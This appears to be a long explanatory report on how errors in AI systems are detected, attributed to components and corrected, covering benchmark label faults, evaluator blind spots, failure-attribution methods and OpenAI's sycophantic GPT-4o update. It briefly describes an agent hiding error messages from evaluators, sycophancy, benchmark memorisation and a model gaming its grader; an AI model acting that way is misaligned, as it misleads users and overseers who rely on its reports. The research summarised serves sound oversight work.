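| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 82 of 138 | 59.4% of the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the faults they reported |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | 200 by one count, 249 by another | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 public tasks | A program flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher made the first count, and five engineers per task made the second |
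| FrontierMath, June 2026 | 147 of 350 | 42% of the whole set | An AI-assisted review flagged problems, and people then reviewed them |

The auditors chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since this audit did not cover the other 362.

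In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a working repair fails if it uses another name. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour beyond what the task described. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails.

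The SWE-bench Pro count has a different gap. Both groups of reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that the program had flagged, so neither figure includes faults that the program missed. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. The two groups differed most over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 per cent.

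A wrong answer that passes a lenient test is harder to notice than a right answer that fails a strict one. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of faulty tasks, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 faulty ones.

A May notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which means expert vetting had let through errors in about two in five problems. The May figure isn't directly comparable because it counted only suspected fatal errors.

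Even a sound test can give different results in different set-ups. A model that writes software works through a scaffold, the program that controls it and gives it tools. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. An engineer who saw a drop of that size might retrain the model when only the scaffold had changed.

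### When the reference is wrong more often than the component

Faulty references matter more as a component improves. Suppose the firm's decision model is wrong on 2 per cent of invoices. An auditor labels each invoice "approve" or "refer", and the label is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the model. (All these figures are illustrative.)

With only two possible answers, the model and the label disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The probability that only the model is wrong is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. The probability that only the label is wrong is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The two disagree on 6.8 per cent of invoices, and the model's share of the blame is

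0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049) ≈ 0.28

The model and the auditor disagree on 680 of 10,000 invoices. The model is wrong on 190 of these and the auditor on the other 490. Both are wrong on another 10 invoices, which nobody will find by looking at disagreements. A manager who treated every disagreement as a model error would think the model made more than three times as many errors as it did.

If the model is wrong with probability m and the label with probability l, the model's share of the disagreements is

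m(1 − l) / [m(1 − l) + l(1 − m)]

This is more than a half only when m is greater than l. A label that is a good source of corrections for a poor model can therefore be a bad one for the improved model that replaces it. The formula gives these values when the label's error rate is fixed at 5 per cent.

| Model's error rate | Disagreements per 10,000 invoices | Share that are the model's mistakes |
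|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% |
| 5% | 950 | 50% |
| 2% | 680 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 545 | 9% |

Something similar probably happened with SWE-bench Verified. As models learned to solve the sound tasks, a growing share of the remaining failures were caused by faulty tests.

The firm's retraining job uses "corrected cases", those where an auditor disagreed with the model. Selecting only disagreements concentrates the wrong labels. If the model's error rate is 2 per cent, 72 per cent of the corrections would be wrong, and the model would learn the auditors' mistakes. Training on all 10,000 labels would be much safer, because 95 per cent of them are right and scattered mistakes may largely cancel out.

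It also helps to have a second auditor review only the 680 cases where the model and the label disagree. Suppose she is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. She sides with the label in about 205 cases, and the model was wrong in about 180 of those. If the job learns only from these 205 cases, about 88 per cent of its corrections are right, and the firm pays for 680 extra reviews instead of 10,000.

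The calculation depends heavily on the model's and the first label's errors being independent. Suppose they have an error overlap of 0.8 because both rely on the same outdated contract. If the overall error rates stay the same, only 40 of the model's 200 mistakes cause a disagreement, out of 380 disagreements. The model's share of the disagreements falls to about 11 per cent, and its other 160 mistakes go undetected. A second auditor who reads the same contract won't find them either.

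### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People often give wrong feedback because they saw too little or did not understand what they saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

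Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluators believed. If developers know that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the positive feedback as approval of grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper by Lang and other colleagues, includes a constructed example in which an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. An evaluator who sees an empty log has to guess whether an error was hidden, and the paper's model assigns a probability to that guess. The paper treats beliefs as probabilities over whole sequences of events. Lang and Forré find that unrealistic for human evaluators, so they assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole.

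Let λ(i) be how strongly feature i is really present in some behaviour, ε(i) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R(i) how much the evaluator values it. Then

true value = λ(1)R(1) + λ(2)R(2) + ...

rating = ε(1)R(1) + ε(2)R(2) + ...

Both lines use the same values R. If developers know the ratings and beliefs, they may be able to work out R from the second line and use it in the first.

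In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code. She cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a security hole that she overlooks, so its true features, in that order, are (1, 0, 0, 1), but she believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). She sees no security hole in the other three blocks either. The value she places on security holes is therefore multiplied by zero in every rating, so the ratings are compatible with any such value. Developers who tried to infer her preferences from them could end up rewarding a system for writing insecure code.

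A fifth block, which is valid but has a security hole that she notices, solves the problem. Suppose she rates it −7 and gives a 2 to the block whose hole she overlooked. Since she saw no hole in that block, validity must be worth 2 to her, and a security hole must be worth −9. Developers who know about the overlooked hole can then correct that block's value from 2 to −7.

Lang and Forré also describe exactly what remains uncertain in general. They write the remaining ambiguity as

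Amb = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here V is the set of values the evaluator might have, and ker(E) contains every change to those values that would leave all of her ratings the same. Λ converts these changes into differences in the scores for the system's behaviour. If these differences are all zero, the ratings determine the right score for everything the system could do. This happens, for instance, when the evaluator's beliefs about the examples she saw can be combined to produce the true features of any possible behaviour.

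The method can recover what an evaluator wants but not what happened. In the code example, developers already had to know that the security hole existed and that the evaluator had missed it. A model of the invoice reviewers' beliefs would show that they want the firm to pay the contract price, but not that the contract on their screens was out of date. The firm would still need its separate record of contracts to find that out.

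Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that an approximate model can be enough. It must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model could produce, and leave no ambiguity of its own. A looser specification makes the second condition harder to meet. They suggest using a capable language model's internal representations as the features, then prompting the model to think "like a typical human evaluator" to obtain the beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model that can imitate a person's answers may not have that person's blind spots in its internal representations. The paper is theoretical and assumes that evaluators can give exact numerical ratings, so the idea still needs to be tested experimentally.

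### Components that have no reference

For some components, a better record or a more attentive evaluator would not be enough to establish ground truth. Most of a neural network's internal representations, for example, have no known correct value. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is an exception, because the actual board position is known.

The ground truth for a long-range plan arrives too late. If an assistant recommends that a firm buy all its paper from one supplier for the next five years, the firm will have to wait five years to learn how that went. Even then, it can't be sure whether the recommendation was a mistake, because it will never find out how the plan it rejected would have gone.

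Value judgements raise a more basic difficulty, because philosophers dispute whether they have correct answers at all. Two managers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the firm should pay a struggling supplier early if doing so leaves it short of cash. The firm can avoid the philosophical dispute by adopting a policy and checking the assistant against that, but the policy is then a reference that other managers might have written differently.

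### What people use instead

One substitute is to break a task into parts that someone can check. A five-year purchasing plan might depend on a forecast of paper use, a quoted price and a calculation of the total cost. Staff can check the quote and the arithmetic now, and compare the forecast with actual use after a few months.

Polat and colleagues tested this approach on 52 chemistry tasks in which the final answer depended on a fact that their program could verify. For example, a model might need a molecule's formula to calculate its molar mass. Checking and correcting only the facts did not improve accuracy, which was 83 per cent before and 80 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance. The program mostly flagged claims that did not affect the answer, and asking the models to try again made 8 per cent of the correct answers wrong. When the researchers also checked the quantity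 that the model calculated from the fact, accuracy rose to 90 per cent, with most of the gain in one of the four models.

Checking the parts is a poor proxy for checking the whole unless someone also checks how the parts fit together. In the purchasing plan, that means checking the judgement that using one supplier is a good idea, which nobody could do in the first place.

Debate is meant to make such judgements easier for a person. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which has the better case. A judge who would never have found a flaw alone may still recognise it when the opposing system points it out. If one system argues for approving an invoice, the other might cite the contract clause that forbids it, and the judge only has to read that clause.

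Debate directly tests which argument persuades the judge. Persuasiveness is a good proxy for truth if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, but not if the judge can't follow the decisive point. The debaters may also share a mistake. If both have read only the old contract, neither will mention the new price. Polat and colleagues make a related objection to xChemAgents, a system in which one AI agent selects chemical descriptors and another checks its work through a dialogue. The dialogue improved accuracy, but the checking agent is itself a language model, so it can accept the same falsehoods and can't supply an authoritative value. These agents cooperate rather than compete, but the objection also applies to debate, because competition can't supply a fact that both debaters lack.

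Consistency tests don't need a judge. A developer asks a model the same question several times, or in several forms, and treats disagreement as a sign of error. In Polat and colleagues' experiments, this caught 86 per cent of wrong formulas for rarer compounds, because the models' answers varied. The researchers had expected the models to repeat the same wrong formula, which would have hidden the error.

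Finding mistakes did not always allow the models to correct them. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), adding a consistency test to the database check raised the share of errors caught from 19 per cent to about 94 per cent. But final accuracy did not improve. Polat and colleagues' formula for the error rate after correction helps to explain why:

e1 = e0(1 − d·p) + (1 − e0)·f·b

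Here e0 is the error rate before correction, d is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and p is the share of those that the model then repairs. The second term covers correct answers that become wrong, where f is the share of correct answers flagged by mistake and b is the share of those that the model gets wrong when it tries again. For molecular formulas, the database supplied the right answer with each flag, so p was 0.97. With e0 = 0.22 and d = 0.82, the first term gives an error rate of 4.5 per cent, and the observed rate was 4 per cent.

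A consistency test doesn't supply the right answer, so p falls. When models regenerated flagged formation energies, only 46 per cent of the new values were correct. The test also raised f, because for one model it flagged 94 per cent of the correct values. Asking models to criticise and revise their own answers without outside information did worse still, correcting 35 wrong formation energies but making 55 correct ones wrong.

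Consistency is an imperfect proxy for knowledge. A model can be consistently wrong, for instance when it reads the same outdated contract eight times. It can also give the right value once, then nearby but different values on later attempts.

The remaining substitute is a planted case, where someone knows the answer because they made the case up. The firm could invent an invoice for 100 boxes and a delivery note for 80, then see whether the assistant approves the invoice. A planted fault tests a whole correction loop in the same way, by checking whether anyone finds and repairs the fault. Lang and Forré's fifth block of code shows how much one well-chosen case can contribute. For long-range plans, a developer might use past decisions with known results, provided the model has not read about them.

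That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI had one model question others about SWE-bench Verified and found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash output parts of the description and the fix, including line numbers. A model that has memorized the answer can pass a task without being able to solve it.

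Even a secret planted case covers only the kinds of error its author thought of. If the firm's staff don't know that suppliers sometimes charge for delivery twice, they won't invent an invoice that does so. When a case tests a value judgement, the "known answer" is just the author's opinion.

All four substitutes are more informative when a component fails than when it passes. If the assistant reads two different totals from one invoice, at least one must be wrong, but if it reads the same total eight times, all eight readings could still be wrong. The firm can therefore send failures to a person, but the retraining job should not treat passes as correct answers.

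## Tracing an error to its component and delivering it there

A failed check on a finished decision shows that something went wrong, but not where. Suppose the invoice assistant handles 1,000 invoices in a day and gets 20 wrong, so it scores 98 per cent. (All figures for the invoice firm are again illustrative.) The score would be the same if the extractor had misread 20 invoices, if the index had returned 20 old contracts, or if the decision model had misjudged 20 invoices despite having perfect information. These faults have different owners and need different repairs. An engineer who saw only the score would probably retrain the decision model, because it makes the decisions, and might teach it to compensate for an extractor that somebody else later fixes.

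Ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a system built on a language model can continue after a bad decision and show the consequences only many steps later. Attribution, or working out which component caused an observed error, therefore takes deliberate effort.

### Replaying a failure with one output corrected

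The most direct method is to run the failed case again with one component's output replaced by the correct one. The firm would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the invoice, the contract index, the prompt and the model versions as they were when the failure happened.
2. Run the case several times without changing anything, to confirm that it still fails.
3. Replace the output of one component with the correct output, and let the rest of the system run as usual.
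4. If the decision is now right, record that correcting this component repairs the case.
5. If no single correction works, try two at once.

The replay requires correct outputs, which have to come from references. A clerk's typed copy of each invoice can replace the extractor's reading, and the lawyers' signed contracts can replace whatever the index returned.

Here are the results for the 20 wrong decisions.

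| What the firm corrects | Decisions repaired | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| The extractor's reading | 9 | 11 |
| The retrieved contract | 6 | 14 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |

Of the 17 wrong decisions, nine become correct when the firm corrects only the reading, six when it corrects only the contract, and two only when it corrects both. One of those two might be a valid invoice for 100 boxes at £10, where the extractor read 10 boxes and the index returned the old contract at £12. The quantity would not match the delivery note, and the price would not match the contract. Either mismatch would be enough for the assistant to refer the invoice, so fixing only one component would leave the decision wrong.

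In other cases, either correction alone would reveal a reason to refer the invoice. Suppose an invoice overcharges on both quantity and price, and an extraction error hides the first overcharge while the old contract hides the second. This invoice would appear in both single-correction rows, and the firm would have to avoid counting it twice.

It makes sense to allow for more than one cause when tracing a failure. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows a review to list a primary cause and contributing ones, and its nine failure categories include the evaluator and the system's governance as well as the agent. A case can also remain contested, for instance when two records conflict on whether a shipment occurred.

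The firm attributes the last three wrong decisions to the decision model, which had a correct reading and the correct contract each time. This is attribution by elimination, so it can blame the wrong component if the list of components is incomplete. The cause could instead be an outdated sentence in the prompt, a badly chosen referral threshold, or an incorrect delivery note. The firm can test the prompt and the threshold by changing them and rerunning the three cases.

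Trying every combination soon requires many replays. Eight components give 8 single corrections and 28 pairs, but 256 combinations in all. Sometimes a simple rule can replace the replay. *AgentWebBench* (2026) tests systems in which one agent looks for documents that other agents hold. If the searching agent never contacted an agent that held a relevant document, the benchmark attributes the error to the searching agent, and otherwise to the other agents. The invoice firm could similarly attribute an error to retrieval whenever the index returned a contract that was not in force, although this rule would also attribute errors to retrieval when that contract made no difference.

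### Replays that don't reproduce the original run

Suppose the assistant wrongly approved an invoice in March and the firm replays it in May. The payment ledger now shows the invoice as paid, so the assistant refers it as a duplicate. The error appears to be fixed, though nobody has repaired anything.

Chance can have the same effect. If the decision model gets a failed case right in one of every five unchanged reruns, about four of the 20 failures will look repaired after a single replay, whatever the firm corrected. The firm should therefore compare the success rate after a correction with the success rate in the unchanged runs from step 2.

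In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested how faithfully replays reproduce the original run. They saved 24 states from a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a language model. Five copies restored from each saved state behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Also restoring that position removed every difference.

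Agreement between copies is not evidence that they match the original. The final score never differed in these tests, so someone who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. Because the experiment didn't involve a language model, it doesn't show how often an unfaithful replay would lead to the wrong attribution.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show why it is risky to skip the replay and look for patterns in the records. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful ones arrived through responses from outside services, but 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way. The first figure alone therefore does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether the route made any difference.

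### Automated attribution among several agents

Replays are slow when a system has several language-model agents exchanging dozens of messages, so many researchers have tried asking a model to read the transcript and identify the agent and step that caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, measures how well this works. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The runs from automatically generated teams of agents average 9 steps, and those from hand-built systems average 29. At publication, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs and the exact step in only 14.2 per cent.

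The main difficulty is distinguishing the agent that introduces an error from those that pass it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The decisive step came when the next agent misread this result as Honolulu and Quincy, a mistake the final answer repeated.

Guo and colleagues' method first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the step used them faithfully. Using the dependencies alone gave mixed results. Adding the faithfulness check raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four groups of failures where they tested it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also maps the dependencies, then traces how each suspicious event affected later steps. A model then chooses the decisive event. Zheng, Wu and colleagues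 (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent commercial models to attribute the failures directly.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, hand-built systems | 82.1% | 35.7% |
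| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | Who&When, hand-built systems | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When, all 184 runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 300 runs with injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | Injected errors in one hand-built system | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the methods use different underlying models and some of the test sets are small. Zheng and colleagues' scores for hand-built systems are all multiples of 1/28, so a single run probably accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

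The last two rows use *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failures. Its makers replayed a successful run exactly up to some point and then injected an error, so they know which step is at fault. Accuracy is much higher on these failures than on natural ones, and injected errors may be easier to spot. Guo and colleagues found that a progress log revealed the injected step in 636 of 811 cases from one system, and they deleted the log before testing.

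Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, report the widest gap between injected and natural failures. Their program learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to mark the decisive step, without reasoning about the task. It found the exact step in 90.86 per cent of the injected failures, but in only 27.06 per cent of the 218 natural failures in TraceElephant, a set introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). It still did better on that set than the rival methods they tested. If word patterns are enough to find nine in ten injected errors, those errors probably read differently from the text around them. Someone choosing a tool for real failures should therefore ignore the injected scores.

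Even for natural failures, experts can reasonably disagree about the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for treating attribution as a rigid labelling task, and collects several experts' judgements and reasons instead. The benchmarks also start with a run already known to have failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes of *Who&When Pro*, whereas in an office someone has to notice the failure first.

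Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a more basic objection, which is that a decisive step is usually defined by what would have happened after a correction, but a model reading a transcript only guesses at this. They want attribution claims to rest on replays that someone has actually run. A few methods do run replays. *AgenTracer*, for example, used them and injected faults to produce labelled failures for training. But none of the methods Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reported measuring how faithful its replays were.

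DeFA named the right agent in 72.3 per cent of failures on the 184 Who&When runs. A firm that relied on a program with that accuracy to address each ticket would send more than a quarter to the wrong owner. A sensible arrangement is to let the program suggest two or three candidates and use replays to choose among them. Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's working instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without them.

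### Locating a fault inside the weights

A replay can attribute three decisions to the decision model, but not to particular weights within it. Interpretability researchers use a version of the same procedure inside a network, called activation patching. They run the network on an invoice it handles correctly and save its activations, the numbers its layers compute. Then they run it on a similar invoice it gets wrong, and replace the activations at one point in the network with the saved ones. If the decision changes, that point carries information relevant to the mistake.

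Copying activations from one input to another shows where information is held only for those two inputs, and the weights that need changing may be elsewhere. Copying at any of several points may repair the decision equally well, just as correcting either of two components sometimes does. Most internal activations have no known correct value, so the researcher has to take one from another case and hope that the two cases differ only in the way that matters.

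Zheng and colleagues asked small open models to find the failing step in Who&When transcripts, and also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. With the best of three prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the exact step in 14.3 per cent of runs from generated teams. A probe on the same model's activations found it in 47.6 per cent. They then identified parts of the network that focused on the failing step, and others that determined the answer, and strengthened the connection between them. The model's own accuracy rose to 30.2 per cent.

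Some of that model's errors therefore seem to have arisen when it produced an answer, after it had picked out the right step. The invoice firm might similarly learn that its decision model detects duplicate invoices but gives them too little importance, in which case more examples of duplicates might not help. But a probe learns from labels too, so it may find patterns that the model never uses. The study also concerned a judge reading about another system's failure, and it did not search for faulty weights. To repair the decision model, an engineer still has to change its behaviour as a whole, usually by retraining, and then find out what else changed.

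### How a correct diagnosis fails to arrive

Once the firm knows that the extractor caused nine of the errors, somebody has to tell the engineer who maintains it. Of the ways this step can fail, delay is the easiest to measure. If the assistant makes 20 errors a day and a correction takes 30 days, it makes 20 × 30 = 600 errors before the correction takes effect. At £200 each, they cost £120,000. The 30 days might be 7 days waiting for the weekly report, 14 for the next planning meeting and 9 for the engineer to be free. Buying faster computers to retrain the model would not shorten any of these waits.

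The path's delay begins only when a check detects the error, and a small sample may take a long time to do that. Suppose a fault affects one invoice in 1,000, and reviewers check 100 decisions a week. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one affected invoice is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

so the firm would wait about ten and a half weeks on average to see its first example. Several more weeks might pass before anyone recognised a pattern.

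Reports also get lost. A reviewer may describe the problem in a comment box that the retraining job does not read. Losses compound along a path. If each of four steps passes on 90 per cent of reports, only about 66 per cent (0.9^4) reach the end. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports a steeper decline in pipelines of agents, with consistency falling from 87.4 per cent after two handoffs to 51.8 per cent after five. The paper has a single author, who works at a company, and it promotes its own remedy, so these figures need independent confirmation. Its observation that failing components kept reporting themselves as working is plausible, however. The firm can easily guard against such failures by sending a test report down each path every week and checking whether it arrives.

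A report can reach a department without anyone there taking responsibility for it. This is likely to happen with the two invoices that needed both corrections. The engineer responsible for the extractor can truthfully say that fixing it alone would not have corrected either invoice, and the records team can say the same about the index. Unless someone has authority over both components, the engineer and the records team may each close the ticket.

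Finally, the right person can receive a report and still discount it because a metric looks favourable. Suppose a new version of the decision model makes 20 errors per 1,000 invoices, down from 30. Two reviewers warn that it seems to ignore exchange rates. Only 10 of the 1,000 invoices are in foreign currency, so the new model could get every one of them wrong and still look like an improvement. A manager with a chart showing a third fewer errors and a note that something looks odd will probably release the new model.

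### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a decision of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In early May, OpenAI published an account of how the update had passed its checks.

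OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

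One of the checks, the trial, was poorly suited to finding this error because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings. If users reward a model for agreeing with them, training on their ratings makes it more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users like the model. For errors that please users, the error overlap between the model and this check is close to 1.

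OpenAI could identify the component at fault only roughly. It had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

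The update mechanism worked well by comparison. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough to act, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The full reversal therefore began less than three days after the release was complete, but the testers' warning before the release had changed nothing. OpenAI later said it would treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if they were based on qualitative reports and the metrics looked good. That gives testers' warnings a path to the release decision, provided that managers are willing to delay a popular product because of them.

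### Components that choose their own evidence

Even a feedback path with no faults can miss certain errors, because the component's own output determines which cases produce feedback. For example, if the firm lets the assistant refuse suspicious invoices outright, it never pays those invoices, so nothing later shows whether they were genuine unless the supplier complains.

Of 1,000 invoices, the assistant refuses 100, and 60 of those are honest. It approves the other 900, and 18 of those approvals are mistakes. Its accuracy on the approved invoices, the only ones that produce an outcome, is 882/900, or 98 per cent. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is (882 + 40)/1,000, or 92.2 per cent. If the firm retrains the model on outcomes, the training data will include none of the 60 wrongful refusals, and the model may become increasingly confident in the rule that produced them.

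In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) study how learning can settle on a wrong answer while its internal measures look healthy. In one experiment, they took a set of school mathematics problems, multiplied the answers to those about percentages, ratios and fractions by 1.25, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the set. The training loss, which measures disagreement with the supplied answers, fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy fell from 67 to about 6 per cent on the affected problems, but only from 77 to about 70 per cent on the others. It isn't surprising that a model learns the wrong answers it is taught, but an engineer who saw only the loss would have thought that training was going well.

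This can happen even when the answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on real, correctly labelled chest X-rays, selected so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from the front and every healthy one from the back. Its accuracy was 97.9 per cent on validation images with the same pattern and 39.6 per cent on images that broke it. In other experiments, the harm depended on the type of error. Adding a small mark to training pictures of cars reduced accuracy on unmarked cars to roughly 60 per cent, but randomly changing half of the car labels left it above 90 per cent.

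In their most relevant experiment, a simulated scientist searches a five-dimensional space for the best location. Region A is good, broad and easy to find, with an average value of about 0.67. Region B is better, at about 0.73, but narrow and remote. The scientist starts with 32 observations and chooses 300 more based on what it has seen. In 19 of 20 runs, it ranked A above B at the end and had found no other region better than A. The researchers excluded the remaining run, in which the scientist had found a third region.

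They then put each run through two stages. In the challenge stage, they compared the system's ranking with the true one without changing the system. The ranking was necessarily wrong in all 19 runs, because they had selected the runs for this error. In the correction stage, they added a few true observations and refitted the model.

| Observations added | Taken at random from the whole space | Taken from around B |
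|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 corrected | 13 of 19 corrected |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

A single observation at the exact centre of B corrected all 19. In matched simulations where A really was better, none of these additions changed the system's correct ranking.

The same approach helped the image classifier that had learned to associate the small mark with cars. Adding the mark to other images changed 33.5 per cent of its predictions, compared with 1.2 per cent for a classifier that had never seen the mark in training. Further training on marked, correctly labelled pictures of other things reduced this share by 23.4 percentage points, while training on the same pictures without the mark reduced it by only 8.7 points.

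The lesson for the invoice firm is to investigate the refused invoices, which the assistant no longer examines. Staff who investigated 50 invoices chosen at random from all 1,000 would find about 3 of the 60 wrongful refusals, compared with about 30 if they chose the 50 from the 100 refusals. But this depends on someone already suspecting the refusals. Zhang and colleagues knew in advance which judgement was wrong and where the evidence against it lay, and they acknowledge that they have no general method for discovering unknown errors. A firm in doubt can at least list the actions that produce no outcome, such as refusing an invoice or never ordering from a supplier, and set aside some staff time to investigate a sample of each.

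### Checks that stay out of training

Training complicates the goal of sending every check's results to an update as fully and quickly as possible. Developers have repeatedly found that a component trained on a check's results can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. Suppose the invoice grader tends to approve any decision whose explanation cites a contract clause. If the firm trains the decision model on the grader's verdicts, the model may learn to cite a clause every time. Its score would rise from 95 to 99 per cent while the firm made as many wrong payments as before.

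A component is correctable only if a path runs from its check to its update, but using that path for training can gradually make the check worthless. If the firm removes the path to protect the check, it will have an accurate record of errors, but nobody will repair them.

A held-out check is the usual compromise. The firm keeps its results out of training so that it stays a fair test, and uses a second check to supply the training data. Of the 100 decisions that reviewers examine each week, the firm might use 80 for retraining and hold out 20. After ten weeks it has 200 cases that the model has never trained on. If the model gets 97 per cent right on the training cases and 90 per cent on the held-out ones, it has probably learned something peculiar to the training cases.

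A held-out check still needs a feedback path, but it should run through a person. An analyst who sees that the model fails on foreign-currency invoices in the locked file can block its release and ask for more training examples of that kind, collected from elsewhere. The engineer learns which component is failing and on what sort of invoice, but doesn't receive the cases themselves, so the repair is slower and less precise than it would be with the full details.

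Even this limited use wears the check out. Suppose an engineer trains 20 versions of the model, all of which would get 95 per cent of invoices right in the long run, and releases whichever does best on the 200 locked cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of 20 will typically score nearly two standard errors too high, at about 98 per cent. Nobody has trained on the locked cases, yet they now overstate the chosen model's accuracy by 3 points.

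The firm can slow this down by using the locked file only for versions it seriously intends to release, recording each use, and replacing the cases regularly. When an engineer needs the details of a locked case to repair a serious fault, the firm can release that case for training, remove it from the held-out check, and replace it with a newly reviewed one.

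## Updating a component and checking that the update worked

When an engineer learns that her extractor caused nine errors, she has to choose a repair. The options differ in how quickly they take effect, how many cases they change and how easy they are to undo. The table lists them roughly from narrowest to broadest, and its times are guesses for an office like the invoice firm's.

| Update | Time | What it changes | How to undo it |
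|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stored data | Minutes | Every case that uses the record | Restore the old record |
| Change a prompt or threshold | Minutes to hours | Potentially every case | Restore the old text or number |
| Add an external corrector | Hours to days | Cases that resemble known errors | Switch it off |
| Edit or fine-tune weights | Hours to days | The intended cases, and others nobody chose | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
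| Retrain | Days to months | Potentially everything the model does | Restore the old model, if the other components still fit it |
| Roll back or withdraw | Minutes to a day | Everything that changed since the old version, or all the component's work | Release the component again |

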